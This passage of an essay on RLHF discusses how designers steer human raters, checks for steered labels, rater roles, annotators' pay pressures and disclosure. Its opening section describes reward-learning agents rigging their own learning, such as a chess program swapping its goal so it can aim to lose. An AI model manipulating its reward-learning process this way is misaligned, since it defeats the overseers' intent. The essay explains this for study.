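Learning is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the right reward function and the agent's actions only help it find out what they are. It is unriggable, a weaker condition, if the agent can't change the reward function that it will learn on average. Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy, $h$ for everything that happens, and $e(h)$ for the average reward function that the agent believes in afterward. The process is unriggable if

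$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every $\pi$, from any point in the process onward. When the parents always disagree, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask and learns nothing. Armstrong and colleagues show how far this can go. If asking the mother costs 1 point under both reward functions, the child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point that a doctor gets.

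The middle case can also go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and its goal is for that side to win. If the program can swap its goal before the toss, so that it aims for the other side to win, each goal still has a 50 percent chance. But the program will be trying to lose, which is much easier.

In most of the interventions on raters, the designers, rather than the learner, do the steering. The definition still applies if $\pi$ stands for the designers' choice of intervention. With it, we can also state the defense of steering exactly. If training raters in partial return, with a learner that assumes partial return, led to the same reward function as training them in regret, with a learner that assumes regret, then the choice of rule would not affect what the system learns on average. The instruction that favors answer A fails this test because a team could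 just as easily have favored B, and would then have learned the opposite.

The predictions about behavior apply less well to designers. Armstrong and colleagues' agent rigs the process because it gains from an easier reward. Designers don't receive the learned reward, so the mathematics doesn't imply that they will push toward easy goals. They have other reasons to push, such as a deadline or a wish for labels that agree. Armstrong and colleagues also remark that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. That describes any project that revises its guidelines between batches, but revision also lets the project correct mistakes, which it couldn't do if everything were fixed in advance.

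The original problem fully returns when the learner both chooses what raters see and gains from a higher learned reward. A robot that directs raters' attention to a feature its demonstrations left unclear has no incentive to steer them toward higher ratings, as long as it picks features for the information it will gain. If it picked features to get better ratings, it would have the same incentive as the child.

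Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent pursues the reward it would have learned under some fixed default policy, regardless of what it actually does. They compare this to an agent that must follow the instructions people would have put in an envelope if nobody had switched it on. The agent can still write its own note, but that note is no evidence of what those people would have written.

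For a labeling project, the equivalent would be the reward that raters' answers would have implied without the intervention. But someone has to choose the default. In Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, the default was to ask the mother, so her answer became the correct one by definition. A project that treats answers to "Which do you prefer?" as its default similarly makes those answers correct by definition, which brings back the mistakes the intervention was meant to prevent.

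### Checks that a project could run

Unsteered answers are still a useful comparison, even if nobody treats them as the truth. A team could withhold the intervention from a random share of raters and test whether the reward learned from steered labels predicts those raters' choices. The prediction has to use a preference model that fits unsteered raters. In the delivery task, for instance, that would mean calculating regret from the learned reward, even if the steered raters had followed partial return. A poor prediction could mean that steering suppressed something raters value or that the unsteered raters made mistakes. Pairs that are easy to understand would help distinguish these explanations, because raters are less likely to make mistakes on them.

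If raters judge some pairs twice before an intervention and twice after it, a team can check whether differences between raters have survived. In the example with the two groups, raters matched their own answers 13 points more often than they matched one another's before the instruction, and no more often after it. With the clearer display, the gap grew to 36 points. A team that checked only how consistently raters repeated their own answers would have approved of both interventions.

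This check detects only differences between raters. If everyone preferred B and an instruction made everyone pick A, the gap between raters would be zero both before and after the instruction. Rewording the question without changing its meaning helps catch this, because an answer that depends on one sentence in the instructions will probably change when a paraphrase leaves that sentence out. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest this test, along with swapping the order of the options and asking several questions about the same value. None of these tests can catch a consistent misreading of a word such as "helpful". They also cost money, though Ghafouri and colleagues argue that repeating even a small share of items would be informative.

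A team can also check later whether raters stand by the result. Asking them to confirm their old labels is a weak test, since people may defend an answer because they gave it. It would be better to train one system on steered labels and another on unsteered ones, then have people compare the two systems' behavior without knowing which is which. Some of these judges should be people who never received the instruction, because Treiman and colleagues' players kept their new habits after the reason for them had gone. The judges should also see the outcomes, as the shoppers in the chatbot experiment eventually did.

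Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose collecting datasets under several preference models, which would also test their defense. If one group of raters judges by partial return and another by regret, and each group's labels go to a learner that assumes the same rule, the two learned rewards should agree except on what the labels can't determine, which often includes a constant added to every step's reward. Any other disagreement would mean that at least one group hadn't followed its rule or that the groups valued different things.

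The labels from the delivery task would already allow a trial run, because both trained groups judged the same 500 pairs. But a match would show only that the method works, since the researchers had assigned the rewards. The real test requires a task people already have opinions about, such as how close a robot arm carrying hot coffee should come to someone's face.

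## Who may steer raters and what they are owed

What a team may ask of raters depends on their job, which developers rarely make clear. Steering can be fair even when it overrides raters' values, as when a newspaper requires its editors to follow a house style they dislike. Steering that preserves everything labels reveal about those values can still treat raters unfairly.

### Three jobs that a rater could have

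Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong.

Raters in the evidence role know something the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's view, such as whether a phrase is offensive. Designers who disagree with these raters still have a reason to take their answers into account.

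Raters in the authority role decide on behalf of a public. Their decision counts because of who they are, even if nobody can show that it is correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single hired rater lacks this standing, but Coyne argues that a group can gain it if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions.

These roles lead to different verdicts on the same intervention:

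| Role | Training raters to match the designers' gold labels | Suitable question | Removing raters who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Proper | Which answer best fits company policy? | Proper if they keep diverging from the designers |
| Evidence about facts | Proper if the gold labels rest on more than the designers' opinion | Given what you know, is this true? | Proper for lack of knowledge, but not for disagreement alone |
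| Evidence about a community's views | Improper | Would most people find this offensive? | Improper |
| Authority | Improper | Should the system be able to produce this? | Improper |

Coyne treats testing raters against the designers' gold labels as a sign of the extension role. But testing raters on factual questions seems reasonable if the gold labels come from an independent source, such as a pharmacy reference. Rewording a question is acceptable in every role if the new wording calls for the right kind of judgment and doesn't suggest the answer.

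Suppose 30 of 100 raters find a phrase offensive, and the designers' gold label is "not offensive". If the team dismisses 20 of those 30, only 10 of the remaining 80 raters, or 12.5 percent, will call the phrase offensive. This is ordinary quality control if the company is applying its own policy, but if it wants to know what the public thinks, the dismissals reduce its estimate to less than half the true figure.

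A project can't treat raters as both an extension of its designers and an authority, because selecting and correcting raters until they agree with the designers removes the independence that gives them authority. But raters' judgments can be both evidence and authoritative, like a jury's verdict, which people have reason to accept because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random.

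Using raters to extend the designers' judgment usually conflicts with using them as a source of evidence, but Coyne allows an exception when the designers themselves want to find out the facts or what a community thinks. He may apply this exception too narrowly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging for sensitive speech. Coyne considers this a small inconsistency, since the project otherwise used raters to extend the researchers' judgment. But the researchers may have wanted raters to notice insults that the researchers themselves would have missed.

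Misdescribing the raters' role is a more serious problem. A company could correct and dismiss raters until they agreed with it, then announce that experts or the public decided how its chatbot behaves. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", because blame for harmful answers seems to pass to people who never had real control.

### Splitting one judgment into several

Coyne advises developers to divide the judgment into separate qualities and choose the raters' role for each. For a chatbot that answers medical questions, people with medical knowledge could judge whether a dose is correct, and a sample of the public could judge whether the wording is offensive. Raters trained by the company could judge the tone, since the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds.

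He would give a representative group authority over politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The division of authority has to be precise because who won is a fact, but declining to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. The group could reasonably decide whether the chatbot discusses the election, but a majority vote shouldn't determine which result it gives.

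One objection is cost, because each quality needs its own raters and perhaps its own training process. Coyne accepts that at some point adding processes will not be worth the expense, but he cites evidence that rating qualities separately can work better than asking for one overall judgment.

It is harder to decide how much weight each quality should get. If one answer has a better tone and another is more accurate, the medical raters and the tone raters could rate both perfectly without settling which answer the chatbot should learn to give.

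Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such weights, even if nobody chose them. He adds that developers can ask which role should set the weights, too. This doesn't solve the problem, but it makes somebody responsible for a decision that an overall score would otherwise hide.

### Surveys and content moderation

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, compare RLHF to a survey because developers collect, filter and combine people's judgments. They also compare it to content moderation, in which a company decides what may appear on its platform, because RLHF determines what a chatbot will and won't write.

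Opinion polling and content moderation have conflicting standards. A polling company would falsify its results if it dismissed respondents for their opinions, but a moderation team has to make its members apply a shared policy instead of their own. A developer who uses RLHF both to measure opinions and to apply a policy can't meet both standards with the same set of labels.

According to D'Alonzo and colleagues, current projects fall short as surveys. They often fail to define the population that the raters represent or to show that the question measures what it is supposed to measure, and they have problems with how they combine and interpret the answers. The projects also fall short as moderation, since they embed rules so deeply in the system that outsiders have difficulty examining them. A chatbot's learned reward contains no list of banned content like the one a social media company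 can publish.

D'Alonzo and colleagues studied OpenAI's technical reports, product documents and system cards (safety reports on individual models). They traced how the company's reasons for its designs changed and found that it disclosed too little about RLHF. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports a similar gap, in that OpenAI described how it hired and prepared raters for InstructGPT but gave no further information for GPT-4 and later work.

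Serena Booth, who co-wrote *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, also worked on the delivery-task experiments, so this criticism comes partly from someone who has studied steering firsthand. *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), an essay from CNTR, her research center at Brown University, describes how several kinds of steering can accumulate. Companies often select raters with agreeable preferences and tell them what words such as "helpful" should mean. Researchers then fit a model they choose to the raters' labels. Each step may be defensible, but it would be misleading to call the result a democratic expression of what people want.

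### When pay depends on agreement

Raters can object to an instruction only if they can afford to. The best evidence on this comes from fieldwork with people who label images and text for machine learning, often for low pay. Most of these workers did not compare chatbot answers, but their employers checked their work in similar ways.

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) observed two labeling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. People at both companies defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects. One reviewer was certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and then concluded that she had been wrong all along.

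In one project, workers sorted faces by sex, age and ethnicity, using seven ethnic categories chosen by the client. The researchers thought these judgments were far from obvious, but the workers called them easy. Most did not see the client's categories as an imposition. Asking raters whether they object is therefore not enough to tell whether a scheme is reasonable, because they may take its categories for granted.

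Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, found more open pressure. They studied 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 people, mostly workers in Venezuela and Argentina. Some instructions contained threats, such as "low quality responses will be banned and not paid". Workers on the Venezuelan platforms had no way to send clients feedback. At the Argentine company, workers' concerns went through managers and rarely reached the client.

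One worker, Gonzalo, had to label hateful posts. He explained that a Latino would read a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but the client would not, and would mark him wrong if he labeled it that way. If his job was to apply the client's policy, the client could legitimately ask for the label it wanted. But it would be dishonest to present that label as his view, or as evidence of what Latin Americans find hateful. The client also had no way to learn from Gonzalo that its policy might be missing something.

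Workers who are paid only when their labels match the client's answers are unlikely to disagree honestly. Suppose a matching label earns 10 cents, and a worker thinks a post is hateful but sees a 70 percent chance that the client has marked it "not hateful". The honest answer earns 3 cents on average, while answering "not hateful" earns 7. Paying the same amount for either answer would remove this difference, and a threat of dismissal makes it larger.

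In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) call it "performative alignment" when workers suppress their own views and guess what the client wants because they fear losing pay. They reviewed 346 papers on data labeling and found this pattern in several studies of workers in the Global South. They also argue that measures of agreement encourage teams to remove people who disagree. The review doesn't estimate how common either problem is, and conditions vary between employers.

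Raters can be offered better terms. Two outside companies managed the raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human comparisons. All the raters consented to their data being used to train models. One company has specialists who review pay disputes, and the other lets raters appeal bad reviews and disciplinary action. These are the companies' stated policies, which don't show how often an appeal succeeds. Being able to appeal a bad review is also different from being able to challenge the guidelines behind it.

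### Could a rater know, object and still be heard?

Giving raters true information is the easiest kind of steering to defend. A shopper who learns that a new television lacks a promised feature can question that fact, or decide that it doesn't matter and give a high rating anyway. But a team can still mislead raters by choosing which true information to show them, such as only the clips in which a car crashes. Raters can't object to that choice unless they know what the team left out.

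Raters can also see an instruction to focus on one feature, and some raters of the robot arm complained about it. But they could not express this in their labels, because the learner treated each label as a judgment of that feature alone. A button for "I can't judge this feature by itself" would let raters object without giving a false label.

Teaching raters a rule is even more open, because the lesson explains the rule to them. The raters who learned to judge by partial return could tell the researchers how much they agreed with that rule, but only in a survey at the end. For a small share of pairs, a team could ask both "Which path has the highest score so far?" and "Which path do you think is better?" Raters could then follow the rule without appearing to endorse it.

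Undisclosed nudges are the hardest to justify, because people can't object to something they don't know about. A rater who reads "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" can't tell that someone chose the wording to make answers fit partial return. This does little harm in a short experiment about a delivery van, where explaining the purpose beforehand could spoil the comparison and researchers can explain it afterward. Companies that collect labels to train a product can't use the same justification.

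Secrecy may not help steer raters. In the delivery task, the open lesson raised accuracy for partial return about twice as much as the reworded question did. Steering can therefore work when raters know exactly what the team wants, though openness may not have caused the larger effect, since the lesson was also longer and more explicit.

Raters also need somebody who can act on their objections. A comment box achieves little if nobody reads it or if raters who use it receive less work. A team could let raters flag an instruction without affecting their pay, send the flags to the people who write the guidelines, and tell the raters what changed. The designers could still reject an objection in the extension role, but in the authority role they would need a justification that the raters or the public could challenge.

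### Recording a rater's standpoint

A team can ask raters to explain how their own lives affected their answers, instead of making the raters more alike. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested this approach, which they call reflexive annotating, with 30 online workers and interviewed five of them afterward.

The workers first described parts of their identity and experience. They then judged the fairness of two short texts. For each text, they marked which parts of their background seemed relevant, highlighted the words that influenced them and wrote a short explanation.

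Many datasets record a rater's age or gender once and attach it to every label. This procedure instead lets raters say what mattered to a particular judgment. A disabled woman might draw on her disability when judging one text and on her job when judging another. Her explanation would help a team decide whether her disagreement came from relevant experience or a misreading.

The workers drew on several parts of their identity in their explanations, and some acknowledged the limits of their own perspective. Being asked to connect a labeling task to personal experience also exposed them emotionally. Raters should be able to decline such questions without losing work.

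The method is also slow. Workers took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, so two judgments cost about £4.80. A project could hardly afford that for every label, but it could use the method on a sample of the comparisons raters disagree on most. The study also did not test whether the explanations would improve a learned reward.

Reflexive annotating also steers raters. Arzberger and colleagues found that it made workers deliberate more slowly, consider other people's perspectives and sometimes change their views. Answers based on the changed views may be better considered, but the workers would not have given them without the exercise. The method suits raters who provide evidence or exercise authority. If raters are hired to apply a company's policy, the company has little reason to ask for their life stories, which are mostly irrelevant to that job.

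### The case for steering openly

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form preferences from cues on the screen. If that is right, every interface steers raters, including one whose design was left to chance. If a team chooses the design deliberately and publishes its reasons, others can at least criticize the choice.

Leaving out instructions doesn't necessarily free raters. In one of Miceli and colleagues' cases, the Argentine company had to classify vehicles at a gas station for a possible client, which let the workers invent the categories. The workers worried about what the client expected, and one staff member explained, "We try to guess what the client would value the most". The client was still going to judge the result, so the missing instructions only made its standard harder to see. Several workers at both companies found clear instructions easier to work with.

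Designers are also responsible for what they build. Coyne points out that the extension role keeps responsibility with the developer, while the other roles give raters some of it. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, it would be unfair for the company to blame raters it paid by the hour. A company that will be held responsible for its product has a good claim to decide how that product behaves, especially in matters of style.

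These are strong reasons to let designers write guidelines and train people to follow them, but weaker reasons to let designers settle every question alone. Coyne warns that the extension role risks elitism, because a few people would make decisions that affect millions. A company's responsibility for its product also doesn't justify withholding raters' pay when they honestly disagree, or describing the company's views as the public's.

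The argument that all interfaces steer also depends on the company publishing its design choices. A deliberate layout can push answers consistently toward what the company wants, whereas an accidental one may push them in any direction, so a deliberate design kept secret could be worse than an accidental one.

### What outsiders would need to see

Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that chatbot users have no way of knowing who the raters were or what biases they had. Miceli and colleagues propose that the documents accompanying a dataset should identify who chose the categories, who resolved disagreements, who decided whether labels were correct and whose product the labels serve. For RLHF, a useful disclosure would include:

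| What the developer publishes | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| The exact questions, guidelines and displays, with dates of changes | Whether other people give the same labels under the same conditions, or different ones under a new wording |
| How many raters the team rejected or dismissed, and why | How much of the agreement came from removing people |
| Individual labels and objections, before the team combined them | Whether a minority consistently answered differently |
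| The rules for pay and continued work | Whether honest disagreement cost raters money |
| The role raters had for each quality, and who could overrule them | Whether the company's public claims match its process |

In the example with 100 raters, publishing only the final labels would make it look as if 12.5 percent of people found the phrase offensive. If the company also published the number of dismissals and the dismissed raters' labels, anyone could recover the original 30 percent.

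Full publication could identify raters through their detailed personal explanations and let applicants memorize gold labels that are still in use. A team could instead publish the gold labels after the project ends and release personal information only in summary form.

Companies may also regard their guidelines as trade secrets. One client of the company in Sofia considered its instructions and labels for photographs of damaged cars a strategic advantage, so it barred Miceli and colleagues from describing them. In such cases, an independent auditor could examine the records in confidence and interview raters without their managers present. The auditor could then publish how many people the company had dismissed for disagreeing and whether its description of the raters' role was true.
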